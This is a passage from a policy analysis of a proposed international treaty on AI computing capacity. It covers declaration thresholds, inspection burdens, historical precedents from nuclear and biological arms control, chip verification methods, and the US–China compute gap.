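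These estimates include data centers of every kind, many of which hold no AI chips. But they are from 2023 and probably leave out some Chinese facilities and data centers that companies run for their own use. They suggest that an agency enforcing a threshold of 100,000 H100e would deal with dozens of sites, while one enforcing a threshold of 100 might have to check thousands.

Nobody has published a list of the states that a threshold of 16 H100e would bind. A university department or a start-up can afford a cluster of that size, so most countries with an active AI research community probably have at least one. The duty to declare would therefore be close to universal, although the United States would still bear the largest burden.

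### What counts as one site

A campus can contain many buildings, so the treaty has to specify whether its threshold applies to each building or to the whole campus. Waltham Cross in Britain is a single building. Ulanqab in China has nearly the same capacity spread over four buildings, and the ten buildings at Nusajaya in Malaysia average about 58,000 H100e each. A threshold of 100,000 H100e per campus would bind all three countries. If the same threshold applied per building, Britain would still have a site to declare, but China would not, and neither would Malaysia if Nusajaya's chips are spread fairly evenly.

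Several companies can also share a campus. Globaia's copy lists two data centers at the same address, Lake Mariner in New York State. In early September, one had about 72,000 H100e and belonged to Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42. The other, which Anthropic probably uses, had about 59,000. Neither would have exceeded a threshold of 100,000 H100e on its own, but together they would have, with about 130,000.

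This matters little for the United States, which has dozens of other sites to declare, but it could decide whether the treaty binds a state whose only large campus has several tenants. A rule based on location is easier to check than one based on ownership, because inspectors can see which buildings stand together but may not know who owns the chips inside.

A threshold can also apply to individual clusters, and the largest cluster on a campus may be much smaller than the whole campus. Inspectors would need to see the network inside the campus to apply such a rule, while a rule for whole sites requires only counting the chips.

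### Computing capacity or electrical power

Drafters can also set the threshold in megawatts, which outsiders can estimate more directly than computing capacity. A threshold in megawatts binds different states than one in H100e because some chips do far more computing per megawatt than others. Dividing a site's capacity in H100e by its IT power gives 476 H100e per megawatt for Horinger (81,000 ÷ 170) and 1,209 for Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (769,000 ÷ 636).

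| Site | State | Chips | Capacity (H100e) | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW | MW needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | Nvidia H20 | 31,900 | 169 | 189 | 530 |
| Google Papillion | United States | Google TPU v4 and v5 | 100,600 | 237 | 424 | 236 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 | 476 | 210 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | United States | Nvidia B200 | 769,000 | 636 | 1,209 | 83 |
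| Google Waltham Cross | United Kingdom | Google TPU v6e | 123,800 | 88 | 1,407 | 71 |
| Microsoft Narvik (due at the end of 2026) | Norway | Nvidia Rubin | 265,300 | 92 | 2,884 | 35 |

Horinger uses almost twice as much power as Waltham Cross but has only two thirds of its computing capacity. A threshold of 100,000 H100e would therefore cover only Waltham Cross, while a threshold of 150 megawatts would cover only Horinger. Low computing capacity per megawatt is also found outside China. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, which has older generations of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, has slightly less computing capacity per megawatt than Horinger.

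Among all known sites, changing the threshold from 100,000 H100e to 150 megawatts would raise the number of covered Chinese sites from one to three, adding Zhangbei and Horinger to Ulanqab. Covered American sites would fall from 42 to 31, and Britain would have none. China would therefore have a reason to prefer a threshold in H100e, and the United States one in megawatts, even if they agreed on how strict the treaty should be.

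Megawatts are also a poor measure of a site's computing capacity. Narvik would fall below a threshold of 100 megawatts, although it is due to have more than eight times the computing capacity of Zhangbei. Each new generation of chips makes the problem worse, because upgrading can add capacity without using more power. A threshold in H100e avoids this, but inspectors then have to find out which chips a site has and agree on how to compare them.

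Whether the treaty counts IT power or total power can also decide whether a state is bound. Waltham Cross has 88 megawatts of IT power, or about 106 megawatts in total with 20% added for overheads, so a 100-megawatt threshold would cover it only if the treaty counted total power.

According to Epoch AI, these data centers typically use an average of 60–80% of the power they could draw. With overheads of 40%, Horinger could draw about 238 megawatts, so its average use would be between 143 and 190 megawatts. If the treaty measured use from electricity bills and set a threshold of 150 megawatts, China might not have to declare Horinger.

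Power alone also does not distinguish AI data centers from other large electricity users. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an estimated total of 10,275 megawatts and up to 500 megawatts at a single site. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw power continuously. A treaty based on megawatts would therefore need to count only the power that serves AI chips.

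A Bitcoin mine can also become an AI data center. Core Scientific converted one in Denton, Texas, for CoreWeave, and by July 2026 the site had about 253,000 H100e and 262 megawatts of IT power. States would have to report such conversions as well as new construction.

### How the list changes over time

A fixed threshold covers more states as data centers grow. In mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, the leading data centers had about 100,000 H100e. A threshold at that level would have covered only the largest sites in the world then, but would cover at least 45 sites in four states today.

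More states are close to joining them. Stargate UAE was due to open in December 2026 with 250,000 H100e, and Globaia's copy shows Narvik opening at the end of the month. It also shows the site at Sines, in Portugal, growing from about 32,000 H100e to 541,000 in September 2027. Epoch AI expects Horinger, in China, to pass 100,000 H100e in late December, which would make China's position more secure too.

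If all the projects open as planned, the number of states with a site above 100,000 H100e will rise from four to seven without any change to the treaty. If a state had to declare a site when construction began, based on its planned capacity, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Portugal would already have a site to declare.

Better training methods put pressure on the threshold itself. As algorithms improve, a model with a given level of capability takes less computation to train. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same capabilities. Suppose the computation needed falls threefold each year and the threshold starts at 100,000 H100e. After *t* years it should be:

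threshold = 100,000 ÷ 3^*t*

The threshold falls to 10,000 when 3^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. It falls to 1,000 after 4.2 years and to 16 after about eight. These times depend heavily on the assumed rate. The threshold would take 3.3 years to reach 10,000 if the computation needed fell only twofold each year, and 1.4 years if it fell fivefold.

At the threefold rate, states would join the list quickly even if nobody built anything. The threshold would fall below Indonesia's largest known site after about two months, Norway's after seven, Australia's after eight and Portugal's after just over a year. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outside detection becomes unreliable below roughly 10,000 H100e. The threshold would reach that level after about two years, and the treaty would then depend increasingly on what states chose to report.

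A threshold in megawatts would have to fall even faster, because chips are improving as well as algorithms. The Rubin chips planned for Narvik provide 2.4 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as the B200s at Fairwater Atlanta. If a site replaced B200s with Rubin chips, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 2.4 to cover the same computing capacity, and further to account for better algorithms.

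A falling threshold makes a state's obligations under the treaty harder to predict. The 2025 draft allows its training thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect. If a treaty's declaration threshold could also change, a state could join with nothing to declare and have to declare facilities a year later without having added any chips. Its government would probably want a vote on each reduction, a published schedule of reductions, or lighter duties for those with few chips.

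### Fixed and relative thresholds

A relative threshold does not require choosing a fixed number of H100e. For example, the treaty could apply to the *N* largest sites in the world, or to every site with at least a given percentage of the largest site's capacity.

On current data, a list of the five largest sites would bind only the United States, and a list of ten would probably add Malaysia. At least 41 known sites, 39 of them in the United States, have more computing capacity than Ulanqab, China's largest known site, so a treaty that covered the 40 largest sites might include no Chinese site. If sites were ranked by IT power instead, Ulanqab would be about nineteenth, and a list of 20 might be enough to bind China.

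Setting the threshold as a percentage of Colossus 2's capacity produces similar results. Ten percent is 147,500 H100e, which would bind only the United States and Malaysia. One percent is 14,750 H100e, and all eight states in the earlier table have a site above that.

The main advantage of covering a fixed number of the largest sites is that the inspectors' workload stays about the same as the industry grows. The treaty also needs no amendment when the largest sites double in size. But a state's duties would depend on what other states build. Britain could drop off the list because American companies opened more data centers, even if nothing changed at Waltham Cross. With a fixed threshold, a government can tell before construction starts whether it will have to declare a site.

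Relative thresholds also rise as clusters grow, whereas a threshold meant to cover dangerous capabilities should fall as training becomes more efficient. If the record for capacity at one site kept doubling every seven months, a threshold of 10% of the largest site would rise from 147,500 H100e to about 1.6 million in two years. Over the same period, a threshold that started at 100,000 H100e and tracked a threefold annual fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given capability would drop to about 11,000. The relative threshold would then be more than 140 times higher and would exempt many sites able to train such a model.

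A relative threshold would still require a fixed one. To know which sites are the largest, the treaty body needs figures for the sites just outside the list as well as those on it, so states would have to report every site above a size set in the treaty. This lower, fixed threshold would decide which states had to declare anything, and the ranking would then decide which of them received inspectors.

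## What a declaring state gives up

How much a state gives up depends on what it must report and what inspectors may see. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers both in the most detail. Its Article V sets out what states must declare, and later articles add checks on how the chips are used.

### One data center under Article V

CoreWeave's building in southern Norway, for example, holds an estimated 20,000 B200 chips, and its capacity is roughly 3,000 times the draft's threshold of 16 H100e. If Norway joined, its government would have 120 days to declare the building, but monitoring would begin on the first day under the appendix's timetable for clusters above 10,000 H100e. Officials and international staff would go to the major data centers at once to stop anyone from smuggling chips out.

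CoreWeave could keep owning the chips and leave them where they are, but the building would need cameras and seals. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

Norway would then enter the building in its national register, listing the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would have to keep about 20,000 serial numbers current for this building alone, with an update every 90 days.

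The draft leaves most inspection procedures to the treaty body. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a visit designed to enforce American export controls, and a treaty inspection would probably look similar. The company first sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the server racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory. They also check that the machines work and that nobody has tampered with the labels. In a 2026 American indictment, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro put genuine-looking labels and serial numbers on dummy servers that stood in for real ones already smuggled to China.

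If CoreWeave wanted to replace its B200s, Norway would have to give 14 days' notice before any chips moved, and the treaty body would have to approve the move. It would normally approve sales between member states. The old chips would count as working chips until the treaty body certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from them without permission. If 1% of the building's chips failed in a year, the operator would have to account for about 200 of them.

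Article V mainly covers where the chips are. Article VII adds continuous checks on what they are doing, using inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If these checks don't give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off. A treaty could include Article V's duties without Article VII's, and states would then give up much less.

Under the draft, the treaty body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Norway's register would therefore reach both governments.

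### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | Grows with the number of sites | Grows with their size | Falls hardest on a state with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | Visits, escorts, cameras | Serial numbers to record and check | Yes, because a national office costs much the same for one site as for forty |
| Trade secrets | Only if the sites differ in design | Often, because the largest sites tend to be the newest | Only if the site has technology worth copying |
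| Military and intelligence work | Yes, for sites that do such work | Little | Yes, if the site also does secret work |
| A list of targets | Yes, for sites not already on public maps | Little, because outsiders already know the largest sites | Yes, because one attack could destroy all its declared capacity |
| Freedom to expand | With each new site | With each shipment of chips | Only if it plans to grow |

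**Money and staff.** Whether inspection costs grow with a site's size depends on how small a loss the inspectors have to detect. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors check *n* at random, their chance of finding a gap is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Checking about 300 chips gives inspectors a 95% chance of noticing that 1% are missing, whether the site has 20,000 chips or 200,000. But 1% of the larger site is 2,000 chips. To have the same chance of noticing that 200 chips are missing, inspectors would have to check about 300 at the smaller site and 3,000 at the larger one. Seven B200s are enough for a cluster above the draft's threshold, and to have that chance of noticing seven missing from the Norwegian building, inspectors would have to check about 7,000 chips.

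The national office that compiles the register and receives inspectors costs about the same however many facilities a state declares. Running such an office can strain even a large state. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the American export control agency for 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think the agency would still be short of resources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a lower threshold to make enforcement more expensive, because more actors would be able to break the rules.

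**Trade secrets.** Competitors can estimate from a register how many users a company could serve, and can see from the list of connections how it builds its clusters. Inspectors learn the most on their first visit to a new design and little more from a second building of the same kind. The draft's rules on training would expose much more, because the state would have to give the treaty body supervised access to all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 operations. American and Chinese inspectors would also both have to approve the run in writing. This would matter most to states whose companies develop leading models.

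**Military and intelligence work.** A threshold of 16 H100e would cover many government computers, including some not used for AI. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist any monitoring, so the draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites. They concede that other states may find this unfair. A state with forty data centers can keep its secret work in two of them and request special treatment for only those two. If a state's only large data center serves both the defense ministry and private customers, special treatment would apply to its whole declared industry.

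A register of facilities could serve as a list of targets. It would mainly reveal smaller sites and what is inside the large ones. According to the draft's commentary, consolidated chips are easier to watch and to disable, and the draft permits military strikes as a last resort. The 1991 agreement to exchange the coordinates of American and Soviet strategic arms was classified. Similar secrecy would keep the register from outsiders, but a rival that received it could still use it to choose targets.

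A declaring state gives up some freedom to expand. This would matter more to the United Arab Emirates, which expects rapid growth, than to Britain, whose largest known site has no projected growth. Two weeks' notice would barely delay a project that takes years. The approval requirement is more serious, because the United States and China can each veto the treaty body's decisions and so could block a shipment of chips to a third state. The draft also lets the council limit the world's annual production of AI chips. A treaty intended only to provide transparency could require notice without approval.

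### Three ways to rank the burden

The three invented states from the first section show how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose Arden has forty sites of 100 megawatts, Belmar has five of 300, and Corvo has built its first, of 60. Suppose also that inspectors visit each site above 200 megawatts six times a year and each smaller one twice, and that every state spends $8 million a year on its national office and $500,000 on each inspection.

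| State | Inspections a year | Inspections per site | Annual cost | Annual cost per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 80 | 2 | $48 million | $12,000 |
| Belmar | 30 | 6 | $23 million | $15,300 |
| Corvo | 2 | 2 | $9 million | $150,000 |

Arden has the heaviest burden by number of inspections, Belmar by inspections per site, and Corvo by cost relative to its computing capacity. Each could truthfully claim to carry the most. As a remedy, Arden would want a limit on the total number of inspections, Belmar would want the same number for large and small sites, and Corvo would want help with its office.

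The financial cost alone would probably not keep any of these states out of the treaty. By Epoch AI's cost estimate, Corvo's data center cost about $2.3 billion to build, and the treaty would add about 0.4% of that each year. The table leaves out the risks that governments are more likely to argue about. If a rival learned enough to disable one site, Arden would risk losing 2.5% of its declared capacity, Belmar 20% and Corvo all of it.

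The United States would face far more inspections than any other state. Visiting each known site above 100,000 H100e twice a year would mean at least 84 inspections a year there, and two each in Britain and China. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear power plants, and doing the same at these AI sites would require at least 84 resident inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so a treaty body could handle this many AI sites if states gave it comparable resources.

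### The nuclear safeguards dispute

An agreement can survive uneven burdens, as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has. It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, of their civil nuclear activities. It doesn't require the same of the states it recognizes as nuclear powers, although their companies compete in the same markets.

West German politicians and scientists objected strongly to the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a State Department intelligence memorandum, Hughes (1967) reported their fears that inspectors from communist countries would steal industrial secrets and that the Soviet Union would hold back West German industry by accusing civil projects of having a military purpose. Even some supporters of the treaty, such as the Social Democrat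 Helmut Schmidt, wanted guarantees that West German companies could still compete. Japan was also concerned about its industry, and the State Department's history of the negotiations lists it with Italy, Sweden and others among the states that proposed changes to the 1967 draft.

Western governments first tried to reassure them about procedure. A state could refuse any particular inspector, and Euratom, the nuclear agency of the European Communities, might do the inspections for a transition period.

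On December 2, 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open public and private American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Carter (1978) explained in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate* that the aim was to show that inspections would put no country at a commercial disadvantage. Britain made a similar offer the same month. In January 1968, *Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Johnson, 1968) announced a joint draft with the Soviet Union that included an agreed article on safeguards.

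These offers were voluntary and left out military sites, so the burdens were still unequal. They were also slow to take effect. The IAEA's board did not approve the agreement to carry out the American offer until 1976, and President Jimmy Carter sent it to the Senate in February 1978, more than ten years after Johnson's speech.

It is hard to tell how much the offers changed West German minds. An undated diplomatic report, *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, shows two West German officials disagreeing over whether industrial espionage was still an issue. Hughes thought the strongest objections were political and military. Many West Germans suspected a secret deal between Washington and Moscow, and resented being ranked permanently below Britain and France. Some wanted to keep open the possibility of a European nuclear force. *The Non-Proliferation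 Treaty and Germany*, an American background paper from April 1967, attributed the problem to West German reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons permanently without progress on German reunification. Hughes's account and the background paper both come from a government that wanted West Germany to sign, so they may have played down the commercial complaints.

West Germany delayed signing the treaty because of the unequal burden and won concessions, but it signed in November 1969. Kurt Kiesinger, chancellor during the dispute, never approved the treaty, according to the National Security Archive. His successor, Willy Brandt, signed soon after taking office. The change of government probably mattered more than the American offer, although the offer made the treaty easier to defend. Hughes had expected West Germany to join because refusing would damage its reputation and its relations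 with Eastern Europe.

### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but has no formal verification system. From 1995, about 55 states negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant facilities, visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the protocol on July 25, 2001.

USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) records the reasons given by the American negotiator, Donald Mahley. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, possibly tens of thousands, and said that their number and locations changed often. He concluded that a complete list was impossible and that inspectors would visit only a small, almost random part of an incomplete one. Most visits, he said, would be to the states least likely to be making weapons,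 because of where the world's biological industry was.

Mahley also said that inspectors at an innocent site could learn the size of a plant's market from its total capacity, and why the plant was efficient from the layout of ordinary equipment. The protocol allowed companies to hide such things, but a company that hid a lot might look guilty. The United States had the most extensive biodefense program that any participant had described, so Mahley argued that it had more national security interests at risk than anyone else.

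Mahley combined these complaints about an uneven burden with a claim that the protocol would not work. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. He also objected to demands that states give up their export controls and doubted that the Senate would ratify the text.

Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed even without the American decision. By his account, Russia wanted definitions and permitted quantities that would have protected illegal work, while Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to weaken export controls. Many developing countries wanted binding promises of aid. The Western states disagreed about how much to inspect, and so did agencies within the American government.

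Pearson, Dando and Sims, who criticize the American decision, give a different account in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. They point out that in the two days before Mahley's speech, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states had supported the chairman's compromise text as the basis for adopting a protocol. Rissanen reported in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* that Russia and Iran were among the governments that criticized the rejection or expressed disappointment. Both accounts could be true, because the group worked by consensus and a few states could have blocked a text that most supported. Because the United States withdrew, nobody found out whether they would have.

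In this case, the state that expected the heaviest burden did help defeat the agreement, but it also believed it would get nothing in return. The American argument applies only partly to AI. Mahley accepted inspections of chemical plants because the relevant ones were few and recognizable, and an undeclared one would look suspicious simply for being undeclared. AI sites above 100,000 H100e resemble those chemical plants, while clusters just above 16 H100e are more like biology laboratories because they are numerous and hard to distinguish from similar facilities. Visits to American sites would also be more useful under an AI treaty, since other states would join largely to learn what the largest data centers were doing.

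### Inspections that reveal less

To protect secrets, many researchers propose inspections that collect only the information needed to verify compliance. Counting chips reveals much less than reading the code that runs on them. One method can check a chip's location without a visit. The chip responds to a signal from a trusted server, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometers from the server. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and non-invasive, and think the United States could introduce it within about a year.

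Proposals for verifying chips' locations remotely are aimed mainly at smugglers, and a government has more resources to cheat. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues conclude that inspectors first need to establish where the chips are through physical checks.

Checking how chips are used without exposing trade secrets is harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six sources of evidence that could each support the others:

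- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The intercepting devices would compare the traffic with the work the operator had declared, and both sides would examine the devices beforehand. The analysis could run on small clusters that both sides had helped secure, so no inspector would have to see the model itself.

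Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the sensors, chip features and intercepting devices until research advances substantially. The methods that rely on people are available now, but it is uncertain how well they work.

A simpler option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only slow links to the rest of the data center. The slow links can carry the text of a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger flow of data a big training run needs. Inspectors would need access to the building and its cables, but not to any code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough, whereas most of the other methods they review need years of research.

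Until most of these methods are ready, states would depend on physical inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and seven of them include it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that inspection takes a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously. Brief, unintrusive visits would reveal few secrets but might miss a room full of dummy servers. Scher and Thiergart observe that greater access can often make up for missing technology, so a state that joined before the new devices were ready would have to show inspectors more than a state that joined later.

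## The United States and China as the main declaring states

The United States and China have most of the world's known AI computing capacity, so a treaty would leave much of that capacity uncovered if either refused to join. Each country's gains and losses would depend on whether the treaty only required states to declare their sites, or also froze national capacity or set the same ceiling for both countries.

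### Disclosure, a freeze or an equal ceiling

In the 2025 dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States has 75% of AI computing capacity, China has 15% and other countries have 10%. The dataset covers too little of the world's capacity to prove that these shares hold globally, so applying them to the world total is only an illustration. If that total is about 36 million H100e, the United States would have 27 million and China 5.4 million.

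| Design | United States gains | United States loses | China gains | China loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | A count of Chinese chips | Secrecy for 75 units | Details of American sites | Secrecy for 15 units |
| Freeze at today's level | A fixed lead of 60 units | The right to extend that lead | An end to American growth | The chance to catch up |
| Equal ceiling of 15 units | A limit on Chinese growth | 60 units, or 80% of its capacity | Equality without building anything | The right to grow past 15 units |

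A treaty that required only disclosure would let both countries keep building. If every site had to be declared, the United States would declare five times as much capacity as China. A high threshold would widen the gap, because Chinese sites tend to be smaller. Dozens of known American sites exceed 100,000 H100e, but only one known Chinese site does, and it holds about 2% of the 5.4 million H100e that China is assumed to have. China may have other large sites that outsiders haven't found, but a high threshold would probably still leave much of its capacity undeclared. The United States therefore has a reason to want a low threshold, even though it would have to declare more of its own sites too.

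A freeze would fix the ratio of American to Chinese computing power at five to one. China would have to accept second place for as long as the treaty lasted, much as many West Germans thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty would rank them permanently below Britain and France. The United States would give up more growth in absolute terms. The world's estimated stock of AI computing power rose from about 15 million H100e in January 2026 to about 36 million in December. If the United States had kept the same 75% share and China the same 15%, a freeze at the start of the year would have kept about 16 million H100e out of American data centers and 3 million out of Chinese ones.

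If the freeze applied to the number of chips or to megawatts, American operators could upgrade to faster chips that Chinese companies can neither make nor legally buy, and the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would keep rising.

An equal ceiling at China's level would remove 60 of the 75 American units, or 21.6 million H100e, almost 15 times the capacity of Colossus 2. This hardware and its buildings cost roughly $780 billion, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate and the average capacity per megawatt of the sites it has located. World capacity would fall from 100 units to 40, so the other states' share would rise from 10% to 25% even though their own capacity stayed the same. A few companies would bear most of the loss. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

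Negotiators could also set the ceiling higher. With a ceiling of *L* units, where *L* is between 15 and 75:

American cut = 1 − *L* ÷ 75

Chinese capacity allowed = *L* ÷ 15 times today's level

A limit of 30 units per country would cut US capacity by 60% and allow China to double its own. A limit of 75 units would require no US cuts and allow China to grow fivefold. How much China would benefit from the higher limit depends on how soon it could install the extra 60 units. That would take about 25 years at Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and less than two years at the most optimistic estimate of Huawei's output in 2030.

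The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies an equal limit to training instead. It sets no national ceiling on capacity, so American companies could keep their 75 units and use them to run existing models. Their hardware lead would matter less, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal gives up the American technological lead.

The US lead over China in AI may be smaller than its advantage in hardware suggests. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China as equal to a group it calls the "G7+" in AI models, but behind that group in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, where it rates the G7+ as dominant.

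### How fast the gap is changing

The gap may already be wider than five to one. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. At that ratio, about seven to one, capping both countries at China's level would cut American capacity by about 86%.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That would put the total at about two million H100 equivalents, or 13% of the world's 15 million.

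Forecasts of the gap depend heavily on Huawei. In a detailed comparison published in September 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are also much faster, its output amounts to 23 million H100 equivalents, against 880,000 for Huawei.

| Year and assumption | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, memory from all sources | 880,000 | Less than 4% |
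| 2028, high-bandwidth memory from Chinese makers only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled memory added | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The main limit on Huawei's output for now is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips beside the processor that almost all leading AI chips need. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Chinese makers are only beginning to produce their own. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing capacity from each gigabyte. Nvidia's output of computing capacity is therefore nearly 200 times what Huawei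 could produce with domestic high-bandwidth memory alone.

Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028. But Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to about ninefold, which would leave an overall gap of about 100-fold. American and allied controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturing partner cannot print transistors as densely as Nvidia's can.

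The difference in investment also makes a lasting gap more likely. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reported that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in data centers as their Chinese competitors. McGuire calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. His figures for Huawei are older than Epoch AI's, but both put Huawei's 2026 output at about 4% of Nvidia's or less.

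The arguments that China could close the gap mostly concern the years after 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, and by 2031 it aims to match the transistor density of a far more advanced manufacturing process. Epoch AI notes that China is strong in this kind of assembly and can still import many of the machines it needs. But Huawei's first stacked AI chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to ship one, and Epoch AI considers Huawei unlikely to catch up by then. Goujon and colleagues rate China as the leader in electricity. An informal forecast in a comment on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* is that China could overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters advanced chipmaking machines while American companies run short of power.

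Measuring in H100e may also overstate the gap. When a chip runs a model for users, memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's even if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei's newest chip may already match Nvidia's per dollar. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably reach a smaller share of their rated speed than Nvidia's do.

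Estimates of the West's chip lead differ enough to warrant caution about forecasts. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but three times as fast in 2025. They still expected China to stay at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. Epoch AI now puts Nvidia's lead per chip at almost seven times and expects it to reach 17.5 times next year. The estimates differ partly because the older one used 16-bit arithmetic and the newer one uses 4-bit, which recent Nvidia chips handle especially well.

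### Export policy and new data centers

American export policy could change the ratio more than anything Huawei does in the next two years. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would approve sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip with about the same processing speed as the H100 and faster memory. Before then, Nvidia had paused its official exports to China because of tighter controls on a weaker chip, and Huawei had become the leading source of Chinese AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

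McGuire calculated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home in a year until at least 2028. If 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output, or about 16.6 million H100e, goes to the United States and China gets only Huawei's 880,000, the United States adds 19 units of computing power for every one China adds. If China also gets the three million H200s, that ratio falls to about four to one. Because the United States starts with a lead of five to one, China would then be gaining ground.

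The policy tightened again in November 2026. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes a new licensing rule for advanced American chips at data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, meant to stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. China hawks in Congress were also pressing for stricter controls. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would not appear in a Chinese declaration in any case, because the host state would have to report them.

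The projections for individual data centers also suggest a widening gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei's site at Horinger to have about 4% of the capacity of Meta's Hyperion site in early 2028. According to one unconfirmed report, Horinger could eventually have as many as 50 buildings. If each held about 37,000 H100e, as Epoch AI expects of the newest one, the campus would have about 1.9 million, more than Colossus 2 has today. Filling it would take about two years of Huawei's entire output at the 2026 rate.

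### When each side would want a freeze

A country does better with an early freeze if it expects to fall further behind, and by waiting if it expects to catch up. If American capacity doubles from 75 units to 150, and the United States adds 19 units for every one China adds, China goes from 15 units to 19 and the American lead grows from five to one to about eight to one. This could happen within a year, because the world's stock of AI computing power more than doubled in 2026 and Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year.

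In the example, China now has 17% of the two countries' combined capacity and would have 11% after the American doubling. If both governments accept this forecast, Beijing should want the freeze now and Washington should want to wait, since any share one gains is lost by the other. Washington would agree to an early freeze only if it valued something else, such as a lower risk of a dangerous race, more than the extra six percentage points.

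The United States and China could both want a freeze at the same time if each expected to fall behind. Beijing might believe Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 while Washington worried about Chinese chips and power plants after 2030. If both were confident, each would prefer to wait for better terms. Public statements are a poor guide to what either government expects, since a country that wants a freeze because it expects to fall behind has good reason not to say so.

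Announcing a freeze a year before it began would give both countries a reason to install as many chips as possible first, and the United States could install far more than China. Using a past date as the baseline would remove that incentive, but each country would then have to switch off any chips it had installed since.

### What each government would learn

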